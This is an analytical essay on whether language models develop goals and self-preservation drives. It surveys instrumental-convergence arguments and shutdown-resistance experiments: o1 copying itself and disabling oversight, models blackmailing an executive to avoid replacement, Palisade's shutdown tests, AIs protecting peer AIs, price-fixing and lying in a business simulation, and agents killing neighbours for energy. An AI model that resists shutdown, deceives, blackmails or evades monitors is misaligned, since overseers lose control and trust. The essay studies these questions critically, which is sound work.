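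Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may affect everything the model writes, or that the network may have acquired preferences of its own, but they don't think the evidence settles the matter. AlphaZero learned to pursue wins without a human character to imitate, so reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behaviour by itself. Heavier training on tasks might therefore give language models goals that come from rewards rather than from the people whose writing they learned to predict.

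### Karpathy's ghosts and animals

Andrej Karpathy, the OpenAI co-founder, calls language models ghosts. Karpathy, in *The space of minds*, a note from November 2025, compares the pressures that shaped animals with those that shape the models:

| | Animals | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Main pressure | Survival and reproduction in a dangerous physical world | Predicting human text |
| Further pressures | Life among allies, rivals and enemies | Rewards for completing tasks; approval from users |
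| Typical results | Fear, anger, disgust, and drives for power and status | Imitation of almost any writer, guessing what a task will reward, flattery |
| Pressure towards breadth | Strong, because failure at any task can be fatal | Weaker, because a model can fail at a task and survive |
| Learning | Continuous, in a body | Mostly before release, after which the network's values stay fixed |

He describes the models as humanity's "first contact" with non-animal intelligence, though he calls it muddled because they have absorbed so much human material. Chess programs were an earlier kind of non-animal intelligence, so his claim is most accurate for broad intelligence. He also exaggerates the pressure on animals to be good at everything, since a dog that can't open a gate usually comes to no harm.

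Karpathy warns people not to think of a language model as an animal, whereas Marks and colleagues recommend thinking about the Assistant much as one would think about a person. The two pieces of advice are compatible because Karpathy's concerns how the network came to be, and Marks and colleagues' concerns the character it produces. Human psychology may help predict that the Assistant will refuse a cruel request, but it is much less help in predicting that a model with advanced mathematical skills will wrongly rank 9.11 above 9.9.

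Karpathy (2025) introduced the comparison of language models to ghosts in *Animals vs Ghosts*, an October 2025 reply to Sutton's argument that machines should learn from experience, as squirrels do. Karpathy concedes that human writing is finite, that people shape every stage of a language model's training, and that nobody has an algorithm that could be released into the world and learn everything by itself. But he doubts that such an algorithm exists, and he rejects the two usual examples of it. One is AlphaZero, which mastered a closed game that he considers essentially a harder version of noughts and crosses.

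The other example is animals, and Karpathy points out that they don't start from scratch. A newborn zebra can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes because evolution has prepared its brain. If it moved its muscles at random, as an untrained reinforcement-learning agent does, it wouldn't get very far. Developers cannot rerun evolution, so they first train a network on internet documents to give it a comparable start, and then apply reinforcement learning. Karpathy calls the first step "our crappy evolution".

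Patel challenged this comparison two weeks later in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He argued that three gigabytes of DNA cannot specify every synapse in a human brain, so evolution must pass on a way of learning rather than the knowledge itself. Karpathy replied that pretraining supplies both knowledge and general methods for finding and continuing patterns. He would like to remove much of the knowledge, which he thinks models rely on too heavily, and keep the methods as a "cognitive core".

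The zebra example is a strong objection to the idea that animals learn everything by reward. It doesn't show that a machine's head start must come from human text, since a simulated world might also provide one. A cognitive core would still have human influence, because the network would have learned its methods from human writing.

Karpathy also doubts that people use reinforcement learning to solve problems. A model might attempt a mathematics problem a hundred times and get it right three times. Reinforcement learning then strengthens every step of those three attempts, including the mistaken ones, whereas a person would review the solution and work out which steps helped.

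### The life-like properties, one by one

Adding tools and memory to a pretrained model gives it some properties that it lacks on its own:

| Property | Pretrained model alone | The same model run as an agent with tools and memory |
|---|---|---|
| Body | None | None, but it can act through software and any machines connected to it |
| Continuity | Each request starts again from fixed values and the supplied text | The scaffold saves notes and adds them to later inputs |
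| Drives | None of its own, though its characters may express them | None from evolution; further training may add tendencies to seek task rewards and approval |
| Self-maintenance | None | It may repair its own files, but people supply the power and hardware |
| Goals | Whatever a character in the text wants | The task in its instructions, plus the steps it works out on the way |

Goals change the most. In a simulation described by Marks and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 had to run a business for maximum profit. It fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations to reduce its costs, methods it came up with without being instructed to use them. An agent could also try to keep itself running because that would help it reach its goal. Experimenters have tested for this by threatening to shut models down.

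Continuity is harder to judge, because it isn't obvious what continues. Shanahan and colleagues suggest that a character trying to save itself might protect particular servers, the process that serves all its users, a single conversation, or a saved state from which someone could restart that conversation later. An animal's body largely determines what it has to preserve, but an agent would have to work this out from its instructions, its notes and whatever it had read about language models.

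### How general the models are in 2026

In October 2025 Karpathy told Patel that agents could not yet replace an employee and that fixing this would take about a decade. He thought they were not intelligent enough, used computers badly and couldn't remember what people told them. His main example was nanochat, a program of about 8,000 lines for building a small chatbot. The coding agents he tried did better with routine code, but they kept mistaking his unusual design for the standard one because they had seen the standard one so often. Willison (2025), in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, agreed that no agent would replace a person that year, but replied that coding agents very good at using tools had already arrived.

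Newer models have made some of this out of date. The unfamiliar puzzles in ARC-AGI-3 are a fair test of Karpathy's complaint about new kinds of work, and the scores the AGI Society reported for GPT-6 Astra are hard to reconcile with the view that language models can only repeat familiar patterns. But puzzles are still much more clearly defined than an employee's work, and the tests don't show how the model would handle a codebase like nanochat.

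Uneven ability has been more persistent. In February 2026 Marks and colleagues reported that Claude Haiku 4.5, when asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, concluded in its private reasoning that this was correct, answered that it was incorrect, then apologised and reversed itself. They attribute this to a strong bias towards answering "no" to simple questions of this kind. Haiku 4.5 dates from 2025, so the example may not apply to later models. But Anthropic also promotes an article by Matthew Schwartz, a professor who built a toolkit for exact scientific calculations after he let Claude look for "Claude-shaped" problems, meaning those that best suit the current tools. His experience suggests that the models are useful in advanced science and that it is still worth choosing their problems carefully.

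The evidence of progress on continual learning is weaker. Karpathy compares the text in front of a model to a person's working memory, and thinks that people transfer some of each day's experience into lasting memory while they sleep. Language models have no equivalent of that transfer. An agent can keep notes, which work well for a fact such as a client's dislike of long letters, but less well for a skill that is hard to put into words, such as judging from a client's tone that a deal is about to collapse.

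In February 2026 Marks and colleagues still listed comfort with "lacking persistent memory" among the traits that developers might want an assistant to have. Sutton has since co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience, according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. Oak Lab's founders have a commercial reason to describe continual learning as unsolved, but the results for GPT-6 Astra don't show that a model can keep improving at a job for months, as a new employee does.

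Even with these gaps, language models show that a machine can be competent across a very wide range of subjects without a metabolism or ancestors that had to survive. But they learned by imitating people, whose intelligence evolved in animals that had to eat and avoid danger. Nobody has yet shown that a machine could become equally general without learning from people. AlphaZero needed no human games, but it learned only chess, Go and shogi.

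## Whether a machine that never evolved would protect itself

Language models learned to write about the fear of death from people, who inherited that fear from ancestors that survived. In 2019, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, argued in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* that a machine would have no such fear of its own. They compared intelligence to horns or sharp claws because it helped animals survive, but argued that the wish to survive is a separate instinct that natural selection built into even the simplest nervous systems. They concluded that because AI systems never went through natural selection, "intelligence and survival are decoupled", and a machine's intelligence can serve whatever goals people give it.

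Zador and LeCun think people connect intelligence with domination because humans are rather violent primates. Elephants are also very intelligent, yet female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males fight over mates. Zador and LeCun infer that the urge to dominate has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

The elephants show that an animal can be intelligent without wanting to dominate others, but not that it can be intelligent without wanting to protect itself. A female elephant with no wish to dominate anyone will still run from a fire. The point about natural selection is stronger, because it gives a good reason to think that a machine would not start out afraid to die. But a machine might still work out that it has to keep running to achieve some other goal.

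### The reply from Omohundro and Russell

In 2008, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro used economic theory to argue that an efficient goal-directed system would try to improve itself, protect its goals from change, acquire resources and avoid shutdown, whatever its main goal was (Chin, 2026, *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*). For example, a computer whose only goal was to win at chess would have a reason to stay on until the end of the game. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later called this instrumental convergence, meaning that many different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones.

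Stuart Russell put the argument to LeCun in a public exchange about the essay, which Pace reproduces in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Russell imagines an agent whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person might switch it off on the way, and the agent has a button that would switch off the person. Russell says the agent's best plan includes pressing the button, however small the chance of interference, and that it needs no hatred, emotion or survival instinct to do so.

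This is correct if pressing the button costs the agent nothing. Suppose that the coffee is worth 1, the chance of interference is p, and pressing the button costs c. Pressing it is better only if

1 − c > 1 − p, or p > c

An agent that also cared about people would give great weight to the harm to the person. Russell's example shows that an agent can have a reason to protect itself without an instinct to do so, but it doesn't show that an agent with several goals would act on that reason.

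A longer task makes the reason stronger. Suppose that a robot must complete ten steps, and that at each step there is a 5 per cent chance that somebody will switch it off for good. Its chance of finishing is

(1 − 0.05)¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

If the robot could remove the risk of shutdown completely at the start, its chance of finishing the task would rise from about 60 to 100 per cent. A robot that values only completion therefore gains up to 40 percentage points by preventing shutdown. The gain would be 5 points for a one-step task and about 92 for a fifty-step task.

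### How a designer could remove the incentive

The gain from disabling the switch disappears if the robot looks only one step ahead. Suppose it earns 0.1 points for each step it completes, and disabling the switch would take a step. Carrying on is worth 0.95 × 0.1, or 0.095 points, while disabling the switch earns nothing now. The robot carries on, because the later steps it could protect do not count in its decision. But it also won't do anything that earns points only later, so somebody else has to divide the job into steps that are each worth doing.

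The gain also disappears if stopping on request counts as success. If completion is worth 1 and an obedient stop is worth s, a robot that leaves the switch alone can expect 0.6 + 0.4s. A robot that disables the switch can expect 1, so its gain is

1 − (0.6 + 0.4s) = 0.4(1 − s)

| Value of stopping on request (s) | Gain from disabling the switch |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40 points |
| 0.5 | 20 points |
| 1 | None |
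| 1.5 | A loss of 20 points |

In the last row, the robot would do best to get people to switch it off, perhaps by misbehaving. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved a general version of this result, which Thorstad (2026) discusses in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. Under certain assumptions about rational choice, an agent will try to prevent shutdown if it expects to do better by staying on, and will try to cause shutdown if it expects to do worse.

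Thorstad replies that a request to stop can change what the agent expects. His dog wants to eat whatever it finds on a walk, but it also wants to drop the thing when he tells it to. Similarly, a robot that cared about people would treat an urgent request as evidence that carrying on might do harm. This is a good answer for a robot that cares about people and trusts their judgement, but one that was sure they had misunderstood the situation might still carry on.

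Carissa Cullen and colleagues tried to train agents with no preference about how long they run. According to Thorstad, their agents collected coins on a small grid and could press a button to make the game last longer. Training rewarded them for collecting as many coins as possible in the time they had and for making each possible length of game equally likely. They learned to do both almost perfectly. Thorstad objects that this can waste much useful work. If a short game offered 1 coin and a long one 101, an agent that made both lengths equally likely would average 51 coins, while one that always chose the long game would collect 101.

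LeCun replied to Russell that a robot's interest in staying on ends once it has delivered the coffee. This is true, but it is little help to anyone who needs to stop the robot earlier. He also thought that designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards, and incompetent not to provide a way to add more safeguards later. However, a machine that valued only its present goal would have a reason to resist such additions. LeCun's other suggestions, physical attack and a second machine built to defeat the first, are ways people might stop a disobedient machine and don't show that it would obey.

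The philosopher Maarten Boudry, writing for Human Progress, proposes that every goal should apply only while the machine is running and remain subject to further instructions. He notes that no chess program resists being unplugged just before checkmate. But a chess program can only move pieces, so this is weak evidence about a machine that could affect its own power supply. His proposal is sensible, but developers cannot write such a condition directly into a language model. They have to train the model to follow it and then check that it does.

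### Hinton, Mitchell and the cup of coffee

Geoffrey Hinton accepts the instrumental argument almost entirely. He told Quanta Magazine, in *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?*, that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can create subgoals "will realize that it needs to survive". Melanie Mitchell answered that people do not work that way, since someone asked for a cup of coffee doesn't try to acquire all the world's resources or make sure that nobody can stop them.

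Hinton and Mitchell are partly talking about different amounts of self-protection. A person fetching coffee looks before crossing the road but doesn't go to extremes to protect herself, because the coffee isn't worth much trouble and she has many other goals, such as keeping her friends. Mitchell's example is good evidence that an intelligent agent need not pursue one goal above all else. It doesn't show whether a machine would take modest precautions for the sake of the coffee, because the person had an evolved reason to watch the traffic anyway.

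Thorstad likewise argues that self-preservation may help with one goal and conflict with another, such as respecting what people want. Hinton's prediction therefore depends on what goals the agent has and how much weight it gives each one.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, asks how much we could predict about an agent without knowing its goals. He imagines an agent with randomly generated goals, so that it is no more likely to favour one outcome than another. If the agent is destroyed, it can no longer affect what happens. If it survives, it can usually bring about the same outcome by doing nothing, and it has other options too.

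For example, suppose that there are three possible outcomes, that the first will happen if the agent is gone, and that a surviving agent can choose any of them. There is a one-in-three chance that the first is its favourite. In that case it doesn't matter to the agent whether it survives, and it might as well toss a coin. Otherwise it prefers to survive. The probability that it chooses survival is

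2/3 + (1/3 × 1/2) = 5/6

Tarsney's result supports Hinton, but only if survival closes off no options. Most real choices involve giving something up, and Tarsney proves that no general measure of power can always predict which option an agent with unknown goals would prefer. Suppose one option lets the agent rule out one of three outcomes, leaving the other two equally likely, while another lets it raise the chance of one outcome to 3/5, leaving the others at 1/5 each. An agent that would be happy with either of two outcomes does better with the first option, which guarantees success, than with the second, which gives it a 4/5 chance. An agent that wants only one outcome does better with the second, which gives it a 3/5 chance rather than 1/2.

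Tarsney thinks the argument is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining almost absolute power, since such power would help with nearly any goal. He also warns that the goals of real AI systems may be far from random. Developers train language models to follow instructions, among other things, and a model that has learned to do so is a poor example of an agent with unknown goals.

Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar give a reason to worry about trained agents as well. Many goals could produce equally good behaviour in training, and Krakovna and Kramar show that in some new situations most of those goals would favour avoiding shutdown. Thorstad objects that they treat all these goals as equally likely, as if training taught an agent nothing about new situations. But a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is also unlikely to steal an albino one. He is right that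 models generalise, though they sometimes do so in ways their developers didn't intend, as the model that learned to write insecure code did.

### Whether competition could breed selfish machines

Zador and LeCun's argument also assumes that AI will not go through something like natural selection. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, thinks it already does. *The Selfish Machine* (Boudry, 2025) sets out Hendrycks's reasoning. Natural selection requires only that individuals vary, that they pass on their traits, and that those traits affect which of them survive and reproduce. AI models vary, new versions descend from old ones, and companies abandon those that do badly. Hendrycks expects firms and governments to adopt whichever agents outperform those of their rivals, and he thinks those agents will tend to be deceptive and power-seeking.

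Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich agree that AI meets the three conditions, but they compare AI development to dog breeding. Breeders control which dogs reproduce, and they rarely breed dogs that attack people. Companies similarly decide which models to develop, and they hurry to correct chatbots that endanger users. Boudry thinks that only blind selection tends to produce selfishness. Fierce competition between companies need not produce dangerous products either. Airlines, for example, compete for passengers who want to arrive safely.

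Domestication is the better comparison for now, because people still decide which models to release. But breeders can select only for traits they notice. Boudry quotes Darwin's remark that man can act "only on external and visible characters", which is a problem for Boudry's own argument. A company that chooses the model that behaves best in tests may choose one that behaves well only in tests. Customers may never find out that an agent ignored an instruction, whereas passengers hear about plane crashes. Customers also want agents that keep working when they meet obstacles, and an agent could learn to treat an attempt to stop it as an obstacle.

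Boudry acknowledges that thousands of years of domestication have not removed the survival instinct from cattle, which still struggle if a slaughterman doesn't stun them first. Language models have no wild ancestors, but they learn to imitate human behaviour in pretraining, including self-protection, and later training may not completely remove that either.

He also agrees with Hendrycks that blind selection would be dangerous. If machines could copy themselves and compete without human control, the ones that resisted shutdown would leave more copies, and a real drive to survive could evolve. So he thinks governments should probably ban self-replicating AI.

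### Threatening a model with replacement

Since late 2024, researchers have tested whether language models protect themselves. An evolved drive could affect these models only indirectly, through the human writing they learned from. That leaves three main explanations when a model does protect itself: it may be doing so as a means to another goal, imitating a character, or following unclear instructions.

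In December 2024 Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, published an evaluation of OpenAI's o1. The testers gave o1 a goal and let it find information showing that the company planned to replace it. According to Chin, o1 tried to copy itself and interfere with its replacement in about 2 per cent of the tests, and tried to disable the system monitoring it in about 5 per cent.

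The instructions could account for much of this. In a version quoted by Quanta Magazine, the testers told the model to promote renewable energy "at all cost" and added that "Nothing else matters". In its messages, the company then explained that it no longer wanted to pursue that goal and was therefore replacing the model. A model that obeyed the original instruction had an obvious reason to keep running, so the result is consistent with self-preservation as a means to the goal the testers supplied. Without the strong wording, attempts to disable oversight fell to less than 1 per cent. Apollo was testing whether o1 could find and use such a strategy rather than how often it would do so in normal use.

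Anthropic's June 2025 study, *Agentic Misalignment*, tested 16 models from several companies by having each handle email at a fictional firm. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair. Several models, including Claude Opus 4, threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. The researchers had deliberately removed less harmful options. Chin reports that telling the models not to use blackmail reduced it but didn't eliminate it.

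One control experiment weakens the case that the models protected themselves only as a means to another goal. Anthropic gave them no particular goal and told them that the replacement would have the same priorities. Most still resorted to blackmail, although a model acting only to further the firm's work would have had little reason to resist replacement. A reader cites this result in reply to *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, a post by Google DeepMind researchers. Some models wrote that self-preservation was critical, while others expressed doubt that the replacement shared their priorities. Anthropic suspected a combination of a desire for self-preservation, bad reasoning about the firm's interests and distrust of the set-up.

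Boudry thinks the models were just continuing a story. The emails were full of hints pointing towards blackmail, and colleagues wrote about losing "our Alex" as if a friend were about to die. A model trained on many thrillers could easily continue such a scene with a threat. The results of later training fit this explanation fairly well. In 2026, according to Chin, Anthropic reduced blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent by training Claude on examples of safety principles and stories about well-behaved AI, and newer Claude models scored at or near zero. But because the training included both principles and stories, the stories may not account for the whole reduction.

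Role-play less easily explains why Claude blackmailed more often when it treated the situation as real in its reasoning. If it were only playing along with an obvious fiction, one might expect the reverse. But a model that suspects a safety test may behave well because it has learned what testers want.

Imitation better explains why models protect each other. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes experiments by researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz. Gemini 3 Flash disabled another AI's shutdown mechanism in 99.7 per cent of trials if the two had a good history together. The instructions did not stress finishing a task. Saving the other AI would not obviously help Gemini with its own work, but loyalty to a colleague is common in human writing.

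*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether a model's role affects its advice on replacing one AI system with another. The model plays the system already in use in one version of the test and the proposed replacement in the other. If it recommends keeping the old system in the first version and replacing it in the second, the facts cannot explain the difference. This bias was strongest when the two systems' performance differed by less than 2 per cent. The test is good evidence that a model's role can affect its advice. But people tend to defend their own jobs, so the model may have learned the bias from them.

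### A shutdown in the middle of a maths test

Palisade Research, a non-profit group, used a simpler test. As Thorstad describes the published study, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues asked thirteen models to solve a series of maths problems. Partway through, the models received a warning that requesting the next problem would shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems.

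OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs when the instructions did not mention it. An instruction to accept shutdown reduced resistance to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. A clearer instruction reduced Grok 4's rate to 67 per cent, and the rate fell to 2 per cent only when the model was told that shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction". Chin gives a much higher figure for Grok 4, about 90 per cent even with strong wording. This difference may come from different versions of the test, since Palisade also varied where the instruction appeared.

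Thorstad considers this weak evidence for wider claims about dangerous AI, because it is one study of one harmless task and most of the remaining resistance came from a single model. That is a reasonable objection to predictions of catastrophe. But a user who needs to stop an agent might not know which wording will work, and the wording made a large difference in this study.

The Google DeepMind post, by Rajamanoharan and Nanda, examines what the models were trying to do. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a similar test and ran each version 1,000 times. Their standard was stricter than Palisade's, because the model passed only if it accepted the shutdown by immediately requesting the next problem, without looking around first.

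| What the researchers told Gemini, or changed | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No instruction about accepting shutdown | 7% |
| It must allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown takes priority over all other instructions, and it should still request the next problem | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that a newer model will replace it after a complete wipe | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the shutdown comes after it has submitted its answers | 100% |

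The last result is hard to reconcile with a strong drive to survive, which should still have an effect after the maths is done. It fits LeCun's point that a robot loses its reason to stay on once it has delivered the coffee. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs of each of the last three versions. Rare exceptions are still possible, since 1,000 independent runs without a failure would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

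Gemini's written reasoning suggests that it was also confused about the task. In a third of the runs where it failed to comply under the original instructions, its reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge. The researchers compare this to an escape room. If a voice announces that taking the key will end the game, a player may think the real puzzle is how to take it without ending the game.

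The DeepMind team showed that the threat of being wiped couldn't overcome a clear order, but they did not test it under the original, ambiguous instructions, where it might still make a difference. Chin reports that models resisted more when Palisade told them they would never run again. That could reflect a preference for survival or come from stories in which a final shutdown is more dramatic than a temporary one.

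One critic of the DeepMind post argues that its results are compatible with the instrumental argument, because a model may infer that staying on would help it finish the maths but give more weight to an explicit order to stop. The researchers answer that a goal someone sets for one task, and can limit with another instruction, is much less worrying than a lasting goal that the model carries into every task. The critic doubts that this distinction matters much, because a model could infer in each new task that it needs to keep running.

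The critic is right that unclear instructions and instrumental goals can both explain the resistance. It was unclear from the instructions which request took priority, and Gemini kept trying to finish the maths. But the researchers have the stronger argument about this test. If adding a sentence to the instructions can remove the resistance, the test provides little evidence of a lasting wish to survive.

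### How often models resist without such pressure

Tests designed to provoke resistance are a poor guide to how often models resist in ordinary work. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) therefore gave models realistic office tasks with an approved method and a tempting shortcut. In one task, the model had to finish some analyses before the company retired the computer the model was using. It could request an extension or interfere with the shutdown controls. Other shortcuts were unrelated to survival, such as taking computing credits from another team.

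The researchers ran seven tasks in eight versions on ten models, three times each, for a total of 1,680 runs. The models took the shortcut in 86 runs (5.1 per cent), and two Gemini models accounted for about two thirds of these. Blocking the approved method raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points, while telling the models that success was critical had no comparable effect. This fits the idea that the models treated the shortcut as a means to an end. The overall rate combines many kinds of shortcut, so it does not measure how often the models tried to preserve themselves.

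According to Fortune, another Google DeepMind team found that sabotage for self-preservation almost disappeared when the instructions did not urge the model to pursue its goal. The instructions that businesses actually used very rarely included such urging.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* covers 19 studies and rates the evidence for self-preservation as "weakly plausible". The rating describes the quality of the evidence rather than the probability of the behaviour. The reviewers had little confidence that any of the studies' results would carry over to real use, and the models studied date from mid-2025 or earlier.

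*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compares research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. It argues that researchers in both fields have relied too much on anecdotes and have sometimes been too eager to find what they were looking for. The criticism applies well to a single alarming transcript, which may be what most people remember from a study, but less well to the DeepMind experiment, which varied the instructions systematically and included a control.

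### Bengio's explanation of the 2026 incidents

By September 2026, serious incidents had also occurred outside these scripted tests. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, published that month, Bengio attributes such behaviour to how developers train the models. He argues that after reinforcement learning, a model behaves as if the rewards were still available, so it may protect itself as an instrumental goal. Imitating human writing may strengthen this tendency, he adds. He compares saying that a model "seeks" something to saying that a plant seeks sunlight, since neither implies a feeling.

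Bengio presents these ideas as hypotheses, and the experiments give some support to both instrumental goals and imitation as explanations. Models took more forbidden shortcuts when they could not finish the task otherwise, as we would expect if the shortcuts were instrumental. Anthropic's models used blackmail even without an assigned goal, which is easier to explain by imitation.

He also expects such behaviour to become more severe as models grow more capable, unless developers change how they train them. The Palisade results provide mixed evidence for this. The three most capable models resisted most, but GPT-5 completely stopped resisting when the user asked it to accept shutdown. Greater ability may make a model better at both getting round obstacles and understanding what people want.

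Instrumental goals other than self-preservation can also cause harm. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, the testing organisation METR concluded that the agents' main apparent motive was to learn how their test was scored. If METR is right, the agents could have attacked without any interest in their own survival.

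## Agents with an artificial metabolism

The models in these shutdown tests would have lost very little by being stopped, because stopping a program leaves its stored data intact. An animal's body, by contrast, breaks down if the animal stops eating. Some scientists think that a system that cannot break down in this way has no reason of its own to prefer one outcome to another. Others have tried to give language-model agents such a reason by assigning them an energy budget and stopping them when it runs out.

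### The cell and its membrane

The biologist Humberto Maturana and the neuroscientist Francisco Varela coined the term autopoiesis for the way living things continually produce themselves. Quanta Magazine gives the cell as the simplest example. A cell takes in nutrients, and its chemical reactions turn them into more of the cell, including the membrane around it. The membrane keeps the chemicals close enough together for the reactions to continue, and the reactions keep the membrane from decaying.

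In 2005 the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo noticed a conflict in how a cell maintains itself. It has to let in matter and energy to produce itself, but it also has to keep its surroundings out to remain a separate thing. The cell therefore adjusts what its membrane lets through according to its own state and the conditions outside. Sugar is good for a hungry bacterium and strong acid is bad for it. These values follow from what the bacterium needs to keep existing, so nobody has to assign them.

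Di Paolo concludes that a system cares about outcomes only if its existence is precarious, meaning that it will fail unless it keeps acting. He told Quanta that a machine would need a body to care about its survival. A body in his sense is a set of parts, of whatever shape, that depend on one another and on the outside world. He calls such a machine a "free artifact" and thinks somebody could conceivably build one. His example is a robot that loses its skills if it doesn't use them and may overheat if it does. It would constantly have to balance these two risks, and it would need the same skills to keep itself working.

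Language models fail this test because a wrong answer does no damage to the network that produced it. A model would pass only if its output maintained its network, and the network began to decay when the output was wrong. Di Paolo belongs to the enactive school, which holds that thinking arises from a living system's efforts to maintain itself. On this view, a system cannot start trying to survive as a means to some other goal, because it has no goals of its own until it is trying to survive.

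This is a good explanation of how creatures that care about things arose without a designer. It is less convincing as an account of what all caring requires. A Pacific salmon stops eating, swims upriver, spawns and dies, so what it pursues hardest is not its own survival. Enactivists recognise forms of autonomy on a larger scale than the single cell, and they could point out that only a living fish can do any of this. Still, caring seems less closely tied to one's own survival than the example of the cell implies, which leaves more room for a machine that cares about something without having to keep itself alive.

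### An energy budget for a machine

*AGI Needs Hunger*, a 2026 workshop paper, turns the argument into an engineering proposal. It describes current AI systems as unmotivated because they pursue objectives that people specify and have no internal pressure to persist, adapt or care. Animals have that pressure because they must keep finding energy. It argues that artificial general intelligence will need an equivalent, which it calls "artificial hunger", to produce real agency, self-directed learning and consciousness. Evidence for one of these would not be evidence for the others, since a machine might well teach itself new skills without being conscious.

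The simplest artificial hunger is an account balance that goes down as the agent works. Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Society*, gave one to each of five small language models. An agent earns energy by answering exam questions and pays for every token, or fragment of a word, that it writes:

C = kTS^α

Here C is the energy used, T the number of tokens and S the size of the model in billions of adjustable values. The constant k is 0.015, and α, which sets the penalty for size, is normally 0.5. A model of size 4 uses about 30 units of energy to write 1,000 tokens, and a model of size 9 uses about 45. A correct answer to a question of medium difficulty earns 500 units, so the larger model has a net loss of energy if it writes more than about 11,000 tokens. An agent stops when its energy balance reaches zero, unless another agent donates energy to it.

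When the agents competed, the three smaller models stayed active for all 30 rounds in every run. The two larger ones used more energy than they earned, even when the researchers deducted the same amount of energy per token from every model.

The researchers told the agents to survive and also to maximise either their own energy or the group's total. Agents told to maximise the group's total gave energy away to revive others, and sometimes ran out themselves as a result. The budget limited what the agents could do, but a sentence in the instructions largely determined whether they hoarded energy or gave it away. Hansen and colleagues use the word "survival" only as an analogy. *Metabolic Self-Organization*, a preprint from the same year about a similar budget for a single small model, speculates more boldly that vulnerability might bring about agency.

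A single balance also leaves out much of what an animal has to manage, since eating more cannot make up for a lack of water. *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent* (2026) describes an agent whose software keeps several needs separate, so it has to meet each one, although it still compares plans by a single number. The paper proposes that the agent feels a need when it is unsure of meeting it, and feels distress when it makes a bad mistake. It also concedes that the agent is in many ways like one that learns to play a computer game, so its design alone is weak evidence that it feels anything.

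Other researchers are more interested in adaptable behaviour than in feeling. AlphaGalileo's *A Life-Inspired Framework for More Autonomous and Adaptive AI* (2026) reports on a paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence* about "interoceptive" AI, which monitors and regulates its own internal state. The team has also built EVAAA, a three-dimensional virtual world for testing whether agents can survive.

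### Scarcity in a simulated world

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) studied language-model agents that, unlike those in the Energy Society, had no instruction to survive. The agents were placed on a grid of 30 by 30 squares, where staying still used 1 unit of energy per step, moving used 2, and finding food added 50. An agent that ran out of energy died. Agents could also share energy, use 150 units to reproduce, or kill a neighbour and take its energy.

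One test put two agents side by side with 20 units each and no food anywhere. An agent that stayed still could last about 20 steps, or about 40 if it killed the other and took its energy. Another test told an agent to go north and collect a treasure within 20 steps. In one version the path was safe, and in the other it crossed poison that, according to the instructions, would soon kill the agent. The table gives the results as percentages of trials:

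| Model | Attacked its neighbour | Attacked when told it was in a game | Went for the treasure, safe path | Went for the treasure, poisoned path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83 | 17 | 100 | 33 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 0 | 50 | 33 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0 | 0 | 100 | 33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 0 | 100 | 33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
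| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 0 | 100 | 83 |

Claude 3.5 Haiku never attacked, and it shared its energy in 83 per cent of the trials without food. Masumori and Ikegami regard the other models' attacks as the first empirical evidence of genuine survival instincts in language-model agents. They think the models absorbed these instincts from human writing, which is full of reasoning about how to survive.

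The percentages look more precise than they are. They are all multiples of one sixth, and the reported averages and spreads are consistent with six trials per model, so GPT-4o's 83 per cent would be five attacks in six trials. Its attack rate fell to one in six when the instructions added that it was a player in a simulation game. If the addition had no effect, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 8 per cent of the time.

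The set-up may also have encouraged the attacks. The instructions mentioned killing other agents as a way to get energy and asked the agent at every step to describe its "thoughts and feelings". A model that is good at playing characters could easily have played a desperate one. Masumori and Ikegami interpret the effect of the game sentence differently, suggesting that GPT-4o attacked because it took the original situation as a real threat. The small number of trials makes it hard to choose between these explanations, and Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked equally often in both versions.

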